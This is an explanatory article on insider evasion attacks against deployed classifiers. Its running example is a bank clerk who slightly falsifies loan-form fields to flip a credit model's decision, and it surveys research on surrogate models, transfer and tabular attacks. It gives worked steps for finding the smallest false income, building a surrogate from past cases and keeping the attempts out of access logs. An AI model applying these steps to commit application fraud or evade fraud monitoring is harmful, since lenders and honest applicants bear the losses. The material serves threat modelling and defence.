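# Insider attacks on deployed classifiers through restricted accounts and small input changes

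## The employee, the account and the classifier

Banks, insurers and employers use trained models to sort cases. A deployed classifier is a model in live use that assigns each input, such as a loan application, to a class, such as approve or refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives credit underwriting and résumé review as examples of decisions that organisations automate this way. Ordinary staff often type in the inputs, and an employee who wants a particular answer can sometimes get it by altering an input slightly, without changing the model.

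In a hypothetical example, an employee at a bank branch enters loan applications into a form with about twenty fields. A few seconds after the employee submits each one, the screen shows "approve" or "refuse". An applicant who earns 2,900 a month is refused. As a favour to a friend or for a fee, the employee opens a new application, enters the income as 3,050 and leaves everything else the same, and this time the screen shows "approve".

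The classifier gave each form a numerical score and compared it with a cut-off, the value at which the decision changes. With a cut-off of 0.50, for example, the honest application might have scored 0.48 and the altered one 0.51. Researchers call the extra 150 a perturbation, a change made to an input in order to alter the classifier's answer. A query is one submission and the answer it returns, so the employee has used two. An evasion attack changes an input while the classifier is in use, without changing the model or its training data, to make the classifier err.

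"Errs" means something different for a loan application than for an image. In the textbook case, someone alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person still recognises the subject but the classifier names something else, so the classifier is wrong about the picture it was given. The bank's classifier may be right about an applicant who earns 3,050 but wrong about the actual applicant, whose income is different. A loan perturbation is therefore usually also a false statement on a credit application, and would be one even if the bank used no model. Knowing the model lets the clerk choose which field to falsify, and by how little. Some perturbations are not clearly false. For example, it may be up to the clerk whether to record a part-time contract as "employed" or "other", and she could defend either.

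### Goal, knowledge, access and limits

Security engineers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and cannot do. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) provides a shared vocabulary for attacks on machine learning.

The employee wants the classifier to approve one or a few applicants who should be refused. NIST (2025) classifies this as an integrity violation, an attack that makes a model produce the outputs the attacker wants, and treats it separately from attacks that put a system out of service or extract private information. She has good reason to want the classifier to keep working normally for everyone else, because the bank would investigate if its approvals suddenly became erratic.

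The bank employee is a gray-box attacker, meaning that she has partial knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker knows only what the interface returns. The employee knows which fields the form asks for, has probably attended a training session on lending policy, and has seen several thousand applications approved or rejected. She does not know the weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine how much each field counts. She may still have seen enough to build a surrogate model, an imitation of the real one on which she can test changes in private. If an input she prepared on the surrogate also succeeds against the bank's classifier, researchers call this transfer.

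Two sources disagree on what to call an attacker who sees the classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the difference matters to the bank. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call this attacker gray-box. NIST calls the same attacker black-box, because the score arrives through the ordinary interface. NIST's usage is easier to apply because it treats whatever the screen shows to anyone with the login as part of the interface, and only what the employee learned elsewhere as knowledge.

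The employee has a restricted account, a login that lets her submit inputs and see some outputs, but not read or change the model, its data or its settings. Of the six attacker capabilities that NIST lists, she has query access and control of the inputs at the time of use. She lacks the other four, which concern the training data and its labels, the model's parameters and the source code.

Even a restricted account lets a loan clerk enter a model's inputs almost directly, which most attackers cannot do. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter only the list of numbers a model receives from attacks that produce a working object, such as malware that evades a detector and still runs. They regard the first kind as usually hypothetical, because a malware author has no way to hand a detector a list of numbers. The form fields a clerk fills in, however, are the model's inputs or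 close to them, except where the bank calculates ratios itself or fetches figures from a credit bureau.

The employee still cannot read the weights, change the training data, edit the code or move the cut-off. She also cannot enter any value she likes, because the payslip in the file shows 2,900, the form may reject values outside a set range, and a colleague may have to countersign. NIST describes a similar difficulty in network security, where methods developed for images tend to produce altered inputs that could not exist, because the fields constrain one another. She can handle only as many applications as the branch receives.

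### Four things that resemble it

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training samples so that the model learns something false and later misjudges unaltered inputs. The employee acts after training and affects the one application she altered. The distinction is less clear if the bank retrains on its own past cases, because her altered application then becomes training data. Rosenberg and colleagues treat attacks on systems that keep learning as evasion, with any poisoning as a by-product, which seems right for the employee too, since her goal was the loan.

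Model theft has a different aim, which is to copy the classifier by querying it. An employee may use similar techniques to build a surrogate, but she needs it only to get applications through, so a crude copy that is roughly right near the cut-off is enough. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, list perturbation, poisoning and model stealing as separate threats with separate remedies.

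An employee who can edit the record or has authority to overrule the classifier can change a correct "refuse" to "approve" without knowing anything about the model. A bank can detect this change by comparing the classifier's output with the final decision. An evasion attack changes the classifier's output itself, so the two agree and the comparison does not reveal the attack.

The last related case is an outsider with a stolen login, who can submit the same inputs through the same account but usually lacks the clerk's years of watching the system. Stronger sign-in checks may stop the outsider, but they don't stop an employee who signs in as herself.

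### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider have widened. *Reducing Insider Risk*, older guidance from CPNI, then the British government's protective security body, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and it covered contractors and business partners as well as employees. Since May 2023, CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), has counted anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, whatever they do with it. NPSA reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses nearly the same definition of an insider as NPSA.

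On the wide definition every clerk at the bank is an insider, which makes the term awkward for describing an attack. The narrower sense works better for the loan example, so from here on an insider is a person, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses access that an organisation has given them. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in Security Magazine, would extend the term to vendors, temporary staff and AI agents with delegated privileges. The insider at the bank is a person, so the example leaves aside the separate questions that AI agents raise.

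The employee need not be the person the bank thinks it hired. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) describes applicants who use stolen identities, fabricated documents and AI-generated video to pass interviews and background checks. The article cites a US Justice Department case from April 2026, in which a court sentenced two US residents for placing fraudulent workers inside more than 100 US companies. The scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans and earned more than $5 million for the North Korean government. PYMNTS also warns that a worker with approved access inside a bank can study its fraud detection models for months before anything visible happens. It gives no instance of such a worker manipulating a classifier's inputs, so the case is evidence only of how people get accounts. CISA seems to share the concern about hiring and remote work. Its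 revised guide adds material on hybrid and remote work and on AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

A worker like this meets the definition. The bank issued the account to that worker, under whatever name, and nobody stole it.

### What the employee gains and what she risks

The employee's advantages over an outsider are knowledge and trust. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes insiders as people with both institutional knowledge and current or prior authorised access. For attacks on classifiers, the knowledge may well be the more valuable of the two. Rosenberg and colleagues report that white-box attacks are sometimes an order of magnitude more efficient than black-box ones, but that real attackers rarely have the knowledge for them. They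 name internal knowledge as one way to get it. A loan clerk will not have all of it, but she will have more than an outsider. Her inputs also arrive through the expected channel, and sending them is part of her job.

However, the employee acts under her own name. If the bank keeps an access log, it has a record of who submitted what to the classifier, when, and what the classifier returned. She cannot open another account if she is blocked for probing, as an outsider on a public website often can, and she could lose her job and possibly be prosecuted.

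She also cannot submit many queries. NIST describes recent black-box methods as needing relatively few queries, typically fewer than 1,000. A researcher can easily submit 1,000 with a script, but a clerk who enters thirty applications a day would need more than six weeks, and every query would be logged. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that many queries from one computer may arouse suspicion by themselves, and a bank can look for this. Input monitoring checks submitted inputs, singly or as a series, for signs of manipulation. One form, stateful detection, compares each query with the account's earlier ones, so it can easily catch two applications for the same person that differ only in income.

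A surrogate model weakens this defence because the clerk can do her trial and error at home. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker who probes offline may leave no discernible traffic. The bank must then rely on the classifier itself. Developers can train a classifier to be robust, so that small changes to an input seldom change its answer, regardless of who submits the input.

So the trade-off depends heavily on whether anyone reads the log and whether the name in it is real. The threat of dismissal and prosecution deters a clerk with a mortgage and a pension much more than an impostor the bank hired under a stolen identity, who has the same account and view of the system but appears in the log under another person's name.

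### Where the research places this attacker

In 2018 Shouhuai Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, made the fair complaint that security professionals were overlooking gray-box attackers. Route Fifty's *Unmasking AI-assisted cyber attacks* (2018) explains that the usual assumption was an attacker with either nearly full knowledge or none. As an illustration, Xu suggested that someone who knows 80 percent of a defender's methods might have an 80 percent chance of evading them.

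NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers partial knowledge by treating gray-box attacks as a range between white-box and black-box attacks. A gray-box attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, have data that resemble the training data, or know the features the model uses. NIST singles out finance as a field where knowledge of the features matters, and the employee is very nearly in that position. The taxonomy lists query access separately, as a capability, so an attacker can have both gray-box knowledge and query access, as the employee does.

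The chapter on evasion fits less well. It has sections on white-box, black-box and transfer attacks but none on gray-box evasion, and its black-box attacker has no prior knowledge of the architecture or the training data. NIST also does not classify attackers by employment. This edition remains current in NIST's own work. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST project page updated on October 20, 2026, still lists it among the documents on which the institute's coming security guidance will draw.

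A draft of part of that guidance has a similar gap. NIST (2026) recommends least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access the job requires, and links it to two attack classes from the taxonomy, but not to evasion. The draft is explicitly incomplete, so evasion may be added later. The omission makes some sense, though, because a clerk with only the access her job requires can still type 3,050.

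No public case has surfaced of an employee using computed perturbations against an employer's classifier. The real-world evasion attacks that NIST lists were not carried out by employees. ID.me, an identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks, as part of efforts to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. A study of a commercial phishing page detector found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A general web search also found no insider case, but it left out news archives and research papers, so it is only weak evidence that none exists.

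Such a case might also go unrecognized, because an employee who did this well would leave behind a loan file with a slightly wrong income. The bank could discover the false figure, dismiss her for application fraud, and never learn that she had worked out in advance how large the error needed to be.

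## How a small change to an input changes the decision

When the classifier is simple, anyone who knows its weights can work out how large the false entry has to be. Suppose the bank's model uses only three of the twenty fields: I, the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros; D, the ratio of debt payments to income; and Y, the years in the current job. The model adds them up with fixed weights:

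z = −1.6 + 0.9I − 1.6D + 0.25Y

It then converts z into a repayment probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). This kind of model is called a logistic regression. The bank approves a loan if the probability is at least 0.80, which means z must be at least ln 4, or about 1.386. This cut-off is stricter than the 0.50 used earlier.

One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, spends half of it on debt and has four years in the job. That gives z = −1.6 + 2.7 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.30 and a probability of 0.786, so the screen shows "refuse". Her z is 0.086 below the cut-off. An extra thousand euros of monthly income adds 0.9 to z, so about 96 euros (0.086/0.9 of a thousand) closes the gap. An extra year in the job adds 0.25, so a little over four months is also enough. Exactly four months gives a probability of 0.7995, which is still a refusal, so a clerk who enters whole months needs to add five. Lowering the debt ratio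 from 0.50 to 0.446 would also work, but the clerk would have to leave out about 162 euros of monthly debt payments.

The changes are this small only because the applicant was close to approval. An applicant with a probability of 0.50 would need another 1,540 euros a month.

### The distance to the cut-off

The same reasoning covers any linear model, meaning one that multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let w be the list of weights, g the gap to the cut-off and δ the list of changes to the entries. The changes raise z by w·δ, the sum of each change times its weight. Among all changes of a given overall size, the one that raises z most is the one in proportion to the weights, and it raises z by its own length times the length of w. The smallest change that reaches the cut-off therefore has length

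‖δ‖ = g / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the loan model ‖w‖ is 1.853, so the distance is 0.086/1.853, or about 0.047. The clerk would cover it by adding 23 euros to the income and two days to the job, and by lowering the debt ratio to 0.46.

This change is the smallest only in a geometric sense. It requires three false entries where one would do, and lowering the debt ratio means hiding about 110 euros of monthly payments. The result also depends on the units. Counting time in the job in months instead of years would divide its weight by twelve and give a different "smallest" change, so researchers usually rescale the fields first. If the clerk alters a single field, the formula reduces to the gap divided by that field's weight, as in the calculation that gave 96 euros.

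A variant of the formula shows why images are easy to attack. If each entry may change by at most ε, z can rise by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum tends to grow with the number of entries. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. A loan form has only about twenty entries, so at least one of them usually has to change by an amount a person could notice.

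### Models that are not linear

In a neural network, the effect of another hundred euros depends on the rest of the form. The formula still gives a first estimate if w is the slope of the score at that applicant's entries, but the slope changes as the entries change. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called DeepFool, which handles this by repeatedly treating the model as linear near the current input and stepping just past the estimated boundary.

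Models built from decision trees, which are common in credit and fraud work, have no useful slope because their scores stay flat over a range of values and then jump. If such a model treated all incomes from 2,950 to just under 3,100 euros alike, an extra 96 euros would not change the score of the applicant on 3,000, but an extra 100 euros would produce the whole jump.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (September 2026), Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues trained three kinds of model on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. They altered only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income, debt ratio and the purpose of the loan. Under DeepFool, the share of defaulters that the logistic regression caught fell from 0.758 to 0.562. For a transformer, a more complex neural network, the share fell from 0.759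 to 0.505, which means it missed about a third of the defaulters it had caught before.

The plain neural network fell only from 0.773 to 0.751 under DeepFool. That probably doesn't make it safer, because an attack that takes forty small steps and remeasures the slope at each one brought it down to 0.697. On the logistic regression, the forty-step attack did exactly as much damage as an attack that takes one large step, as the linear formula predicts, because the weights are the same everywhere and so the slope is the same at every step.

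All of these attacks had full access to the models, which the clerk lacks. Some of the changes may also have been large. The one-step and forty-step attacks could move a field by up to a tenth of its range, and the highest annual income in the raw data was 8.7 million dollars, against a median of 64,000. Unless the researchers' data cleaning removed the top earners, a tenth of that range is far more than anyone could hide on a payslip. Niewzwaag and colleagues call the attacks stylised and note that they leave out the checks lenders make.

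### What "subtle" means for a picture and for a form

Image researchers limit how much each pixel can change as a proxy for keeping the change invisible. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allows each colour value in two collections of small pictures to move by up to 3 percent of its range, a change that is hard to see. For larger photographs it allows up to 20 percent, which is a common setting in such tests but which a viewer would probably notice.

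A changed entry on a form is subtle if it is plausible, agrees with the other entries and is hard to check against a document or an outside record. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of rule that an altered record can break. Structure constraints apply to one field at a time. For example, a yes-or-no field cannot hold 0.5. Relation constraints apply between fields. A Lending Club record, for example, contains the loan amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment, and the first three determine the fourth. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month has an instalment of 332, so a record that lists 300 for that loan breaks the constraint.

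The bank's form has a similar link between income and debt ratio. The applicant pays 1,500 euros a month on debt, which is half of the 3,000-euro income. If the clerk enters an income of 3,096 euros and leaves the ratio at 0.50, the two entries disagree. If the form calculates the ratio itself, the entries agree, and the higher income also lowers the ratio. This consistency rule is meant to catch errors, but it reduces the false increase the clerk needs from 96 euros to about 75.

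The distance formula also leaves out the chance that somebody checks the altered values. A payslip in the file would quickly expose 75 euros added to the applicant's income, but five extra months in the job might go unnoticed if the bank relies on the applicant's word for the starting date. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's effort, meaning how many fields she alters and by how much, whereas image researchers would measure how visible the change is.

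### Attacks on tabular data since 2021

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues were among the first to adapt image attacks to tabular data, which is data in rows and columns such as loan records, while taking a human checker into account. They trained a decision-tree model on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields each. The model refused applications with a risk score above 0.192. It correctly refused 82 of the bad risks in the test data, and the researchers used three existing attack algorithms to try to get those 82 accepted.

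At first none of the attacks succeeded, because the algorithms assumed a cut-off of 0.50 and stopped as soon as the risk score was below that, even though the model still refused at that score. Once the researchers supplied the real cut-off, all three algorithms succeeded every time. However, many of the altered values were impossible, up to 87 percent for one algorithm.

Cartella and colleagues then added constraints. They rounded each value to a valid one and froze four fields that an applicant could not change, including age and credit history. They also assumed that human investigators look at 10 of the 20 fields, and penalized the algorithm more for changing those fields. With one algorithm, the number of altered fields that an investigator would check fell from 592 to 214 across all cases. The attack's success rate stayed at 100 percent throughout. In one case, changing only the entry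 for the applicant's current account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a refusal into an acceptance.

The perfect score comes from a small model that the researchers could query freely, and no investigator looked at the altered forms. The researchers also tested a real fraud detection system, which they did not name. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and the system accepted 6 of them (13.6 percent) without human review.

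Researchers have disagreed about whether constraints protect a model. Sheatsley and colleagues argued that they do, because few altered records could both satisfy the constraints and fool the classifier. Ben-Tov and colleagues later used the same type of constraint with an attack better suited to tables, and 87.6 percent of their altered records did both, compared with at most 60 percent in the earlier work.

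Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, explain much of the disagreement by attacking the same models under different test procedures. On Lending Club loans, they first ran an attack that ignored the rules for valid records, then discarded the invalid ones. On average, only 3.7 valid records changed the model's decision, compared with 2,071 when the attack corrected the instalment after every step and 2,832 when it also left alone the fields a borrower can't control. The test set had roughly 27,000 loans. The first procedure mostly measured the attack's failure to produce valid records, so its low count is weak evidence that the models were safe. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 systematic review, cites a study in which up to 99 percent of generated samples broke the rules, and that figure is equally weak evidence of safety.

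Zeng and colleagues got a very different result on a set of online card payments. Their attack produced about 94 successful records when it enforced valid categories, but freezing the fields a fraudster cannot edit cut this to about 4. Plausibility rules had done little to protect the loan model, whereas the payment model relied heavily on information outside the attacker's control. It therefore matters to the bank how much of the score comes from what the clerk types and how much from records the bank fetches itself.

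Published success rates may not reflect the clerk's easiest option, which is to use discretion over a categorical field, such as how to record a part-time contract. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attack methods, found that nearly all of them change numbers and largely ignore categories. On data made up mostly of categories, some methods altered at most 1 percent of the categorical fields and 72 percent or more of the numerical ones.

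### What the screen gives back

Without the weights, the clerk has to learn from the classifier's answers, and she learns very little from each query if the screen shows only "approve" or "refuse". Incomes of 3,010, 3,050 and 3,090 all produce "refuse", and nothing indicates that the third is nearly enough. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that labels flip only near the boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels has no smooth quantity to improve. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds that this confines the search to a narrow region.

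Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the range in which the tipping point lies. If only the income varies, finding the tipping point to within 10 euros in a range of 500 takes about six answers. The number grows quickly when there are many fields and the attacker doesn't know which of them matter.

A score removes most of this uncertainty, because the clerk can see progress even while the answer is still "refuse". At 3,050 euros the probability is 0.793, up from 0.786. In a logistic regression, she can convert a displayed probability exactly back into z, so if she knows the cut-off, she can calculate the gap from the first refusal. With a second score, for a form that differs only in income, she can calculate how much income changes z. In a more complicated model, the same comparison gives only the local slope, but the most efficient attacks need that slope. Lunghi and colleagues list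 one well-known black-box attack that estimates slopes from scores, and several others that use decisions alone.

A displayed reason such as "debt payments too high relative to income" narrows twenty candidate fields to one or two, though it does not show how large a change is needed. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on tabular models that reads only labels and succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, with what the paper calls a small number of queries. The attack ranks fields using SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. Calculating these values normally takes many evaluations of the model, so an attacker limited to labels would need to get the ranking somewhere else, and displayed reasons reveal part of it.

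### How many tries an employee has

Yuan and colleagues report the most recent results for label-only attacks. They tested their method on 1,000 images from each of three standard datasets. Each attack had to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class while staying within the pixel limit. The table below shows how often the method succeeded and how long a clerk who enters thirty applications a day would need to make the same number of queries.

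| Queries per picture | Working days at thirty a day | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 14.4% | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 24.6% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 69.5% | 21.6% | 35.6% |
| 5,000 | 167 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The best of the five older methods tested succeeded 14.1 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, less than half the new method's rate. Against models trained to resist small changes, even the new method succeeded at most 5.7 percent of the time after 5,000 queries. Starting with thirty ImageNet pictures of the target class instead of one raised the success rate after 5,000 queries from 40.2 to 77.4 percent. A loan clerk, who has seen far more than thirty approved applications, could have a similar advantage.

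Comparable query counts for score-based attacks on tabular models are harder to find. Zeng and colleagues ran one such attack, Square Attack, on four financial data sets, but they report its running time and the damage, not its queries. They also made a partial check with HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. On the tree model for Lending Club loans, the two attacks did almost the same damage. The model's precision-recall score, which measures how well it ranks bad loans above good ones, ended at 0.185 under HopSkipJump and 0.179 under Square Attack. The HopSkipJump figure comes from a single run, because the attack needed too much computation to repeat everywhere, but it suggests that hiding the score slows an attack without weakening it much.

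The query counts for pictures are almost certainly too high for a loan form. The clerk in the opening example needed only two queries and no algorithm. Even the smallest of these pictures contains 3,072 numbers, while the form has twenty fields, most of them fixed by documents or by the bank's own systems. The bank's classifier also has only two possible answers, so the clerk doesn't have to produce one particular class out of a hundred.

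However, thirty applications a day is her whole workload, and most are for other applicants. The number of times she resubmits one person's application might attract attention. We found no published figure for how many resubmissions are normal at a bank. One or two would pass as corrected typing errors, but six, with only the income changing, would be hard to explain. Lunghi and colleagues describe a similar risk for card fraudsters, who can learn a detector's behaviour by trial and error but may have some of their stolen cards blocked in the process.

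She can reduce the number of tries by overstating the income more. Adding a flat 300 euros, without changing the debt ratio, gets an approval on the first attempt for any applicant whose probability was already about 0.754 or higher. But for the applicant on 3,000 euros, that is about three times the 96 euros needed. If the screen shows a score, she can get close to 96 euros in two or three entries. If the bank hides the score, she has to either make more entries, which the access log records, or put a larger false figure in the file.

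## What partial knowledge of the model is worth

A clerk who knows enough about the model can avoid both the extra entries and the large false figure, because she can work out the change before she submits anything. The term "gray-box" fits a person who knows only what the form asks for, and it fits equally well a person who knows everything except the weights. It is more useful to list what an employee might know:

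- the features, meaning the pieces of information that enter the score
- the type of model, such as a logistic regression or a set of decision trees
- some past cases and their outcomes
- the cut-off
- the reasons the bank gave for past refusals

Some of this knowledge is easy to get. The clerk sees past cases every day and may have to explain refusals to customers. The features are harder to learn, because the form may ask for things the model ignores, and the bank may add records that never appear on the form. A manager might mention the cut-off in a meeting, but the type of model rarely comes up at a branch.

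### The FAIL model

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces the FAIL model, which describes an attacker along four dimensions. Features are the inputs the attacker knows the classifier uses. Algorithm covers the type of model, how its developers trained it and its parameters, so the cut-off fits best here. Instances are the labelled training cases the attacker has. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. The paper treats limits on queries separately, as part of the attacker's budget.

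According to the paper, the older labels are too rigid for real systems. A commercial malware detector may combine a published design with private data, and some of its features may be public while others are secret. Calling its attacker "black-box" or "white-box" doesn't specify which of these the attacker knows.

At the invented bank, the clerk knows the form's fields and has seen several thousand cases, mostly from one branch. She knows almost nothing about the algorithm, but she has more leverage than anyone else because she types in the values. A credit analyst who monitors the loan book has the full list of features, the cut-off and years of applications with their scores, but usually can't enter an application. The data scientist who trained the model knows everything about it and has no leverage either. (Since this person can read the model, the login is not a restricted account.)

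Knowledge of the model and the ability to exploit it tend to belong to different people. The bank is most exposed when one person has both, for instance when an analyst moves to a branch or tells a clerk the weights. An organisation can also give out the knowledge itself, as happened in Colombia when officials received a scoring formula.

### Replacing queries with a surrogate

The clerk can also approximate the model from past decisions. She copies the entries and outcomes of 300 past applications into a spreadsheet and fits a logistic regression to 250 of them, which takes ordinary statistics software a few seconds. She uses the other 50 to check how often this surrogate predicts the bank's decision. Then she enters a new applicant's true figures into the surrogate, which refuses the application, and raises the income until it approves. She adds a margin in case the surrogate is slightly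 off and submits the application to the bank's model once. The access log then contains one ordinary approval and no earlier refusal to compare it with.

The surrogate does not have to recover the bank's actual weights. The 96 euros in the earlier calculation was the gap to the cut-off divided by the weight on income, and doubling every number in the model would double both the gap and the weight, leaving the 96 euros unchanged. Outcomes alone are therefore enough in principle, but they have to include applicants near the cut-off, because an approved applicant with a probability of 0.95 gives her almost no information about where the cut-off lies.

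If the screen shows scores, she needs far fewer cases. The invented model has four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights. Each displayed probability converts into z and gives one equation, so four sufficiently different applications determine all four numbers. A linear model that used all twenty fields would require twenty-one applications. Rounding makes the results slightly less accurate. If the screen shows 0.79 instead of 0.786, the error in z is equivalent to about 28 euros of income.

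### Why an input that works at home can fail at the bank

Transfer fails when the surrogate and the real model disagree about the altered input, and they can disagree for several reasons.

Suppose the bank also uses a credit bureau record that the clerk never sees. People with good records tend to earn more, so her surrogate attributes some of the record's effect to income. If it estimates the weight on income as 1.2 instead of 0.9, she will conclude that 72 euros is enough. In the bank's model, 72 euros raises the probability only to 0.797, which is still below 0.80.

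Her cases may also differ from the bank's training data, because they come from one branch or from an earlier year. The bank's model may also be of a different type from hers. She might add 96 euros based on a logistic regression, but this would not change the score of a tree model that is flat over that range.

Suciu and colleagues tested these differences one at a time on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They used an attack that keeps changing the most influential pixels until the attacker's own model makes a mistake, and ran it 100 times in each setting.

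| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| The edges of every image (two settings) | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| One hidden layer of the network | 99% | 10% |
| Half the neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30 percent of the training cases | 93% | 18% |

Any one of these gaps cut the success rate from 80 percent to 20 percent or less, and missing features lowered it the most. The attacker could not have foreseen this drop, because the success rate on the surrogate stayed between 67 and 99 percent.

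These numbers probably overstate how hard the attack is for the clerk. The attack stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, so the altered image lies just past the surrogate's boundary, and a small difference between the two models is enough to make the attack fail. The clerk can push the image further past the boundary. Earlier work had reported transfer rates above 80 percent, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to how the earlier attackers built their training sets, which gave them a closer copy of the target.

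How much of the image an attacker could change mattered as much as what the attacker knew. An attacker who knew everything but could change only 18 percent of each image succeeded 4 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 34 percent when the attacker could change 41 percent of the image, and to the full 80 percent when the attacker could change 62 percent.

### Knowledge levels in bank fraud detection

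The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Politecnico di Milano. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) simulated a thief who controls customers' online accounts and tries to get transfers to an accomplice past a bank's fraud detector. It used two sets of real transactions from one bank, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Neither contained frauds, so the team added invented ones with the help of bank staff.

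The simulated thief trained a surrogate, tried different times for each transfer, and sent only the transfers that the surrogate classified as legitimate. The researchers trained the detectors on the newer data and set them to flag the most suspicious 1 percent of transactions, about as many as a bank can check by hand. They then varied what the thief knew. The table shows the share of submitted transfers that got past three of the six detectors when the thief attempted five transfers of 15,000 euros per victim.

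| What the thief had | Random forest (many decision trees) | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| The detector's own training data | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Older data and the detector's features | 65% | 93% | 100% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Carminati and colleagues conclude that extra knowledge adds little until it is complete. Their results support this only for a thief who already knows a lot. Even the least informed thief in their study had half a million real transactions from the same bank and a month of each victim's history, data they call very difficult to obtain. An outsider with no data might gain much more from the first piece of knowledge. The 100 percent result for complete knowledge is also nearly guaranteed, because a thief with an exact copy of the detector can discard every transfer that the copy would flag.

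Full knowledge mainly helped the thief avoid detection. Against the random forest, a thief who knew only the features sent 69 percent of the planned transfers and stole 8.3 million euros, but the detector caught 66 percent of the attacks. With full knowledge, the thief sent 32 percent of the transfers, stole a slightly smaller 7.7 million euros, and was never detected. When the transfers were smaller, full knowledge also roughly doubled the amount stolen. For an employee whose name is in the access log, going undetected may well matter more than the amount.

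The study's white-box example is a bank intern who has collected all the information. Its appendix tests an internal attacker who can feed altered records straight into the system, which is close to what a clerk does. The attacker's surrogate was a neural network with the same training data and features as the target, a random forest, so only the type of model differed. The best attack fooled the surrogate 99.3 percent of the time but the random forest only 16.1 percent of the time, even with large changes. The surrogate that Cartella and colleagues used against a working fraud system did about as poorly.

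The attack transferred poorly here, even though the random forest surrogate in the main experiment did well against a neural network. The difference is probably due to the attack method. The main attack looked for money transfers that resembled the customer's normal behaviour, and any sensible detector tends to pass those. The appendix attack followed the gradients of one particular network, including its quirks. If this explanation is right, the clerk's method of overstating income should transfer well, because nearly every credit model gives higher incomes better scores.

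### When the score is visible

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked the filter that Google's Chrome browser used to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The filter was a logistic regression, like the bank's invented model, but with 2,130 rules instead of three fields. The white-box attacker knew the rules and their weights, and the gray-box attacker knew only the rules. The black-box attacker knew neither, and altered pieces of the page while watching the score.

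All three succeeded every time, in less than a second per page on average, without changing how the page looked or worked. Lei and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the score and submit as many queries as needed. Under those conditions, knowledge of the model saves effort but does not change the outcome. They also tried their altered pages on a competing product, Bitdefender's TrafficLight, whose workings they did not know, and up to 81.25 percent evaded it. That is far above the transfer rates in the digit experiment, perhaps because the attack removes the features that any phishing detector would look for.

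These studies are now six or more years old. A more recent one, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, found a clearer benefit from partial knowledge. They built a small liquid-mixing plant with commercial industrial controllers and trained an attacker by trial and error to delay control messages, which wears out valves and spoils the mixture. Five neural networks watched for intrusions. The researchers measured how far recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, fell at each level of knowledge:

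- by 17 to 28 percent when the attacker knew nothing about the detector
- by 29 to 69 percent with partial knowledge, such as features that are public
- by up to 99.95 percent with full knowledge

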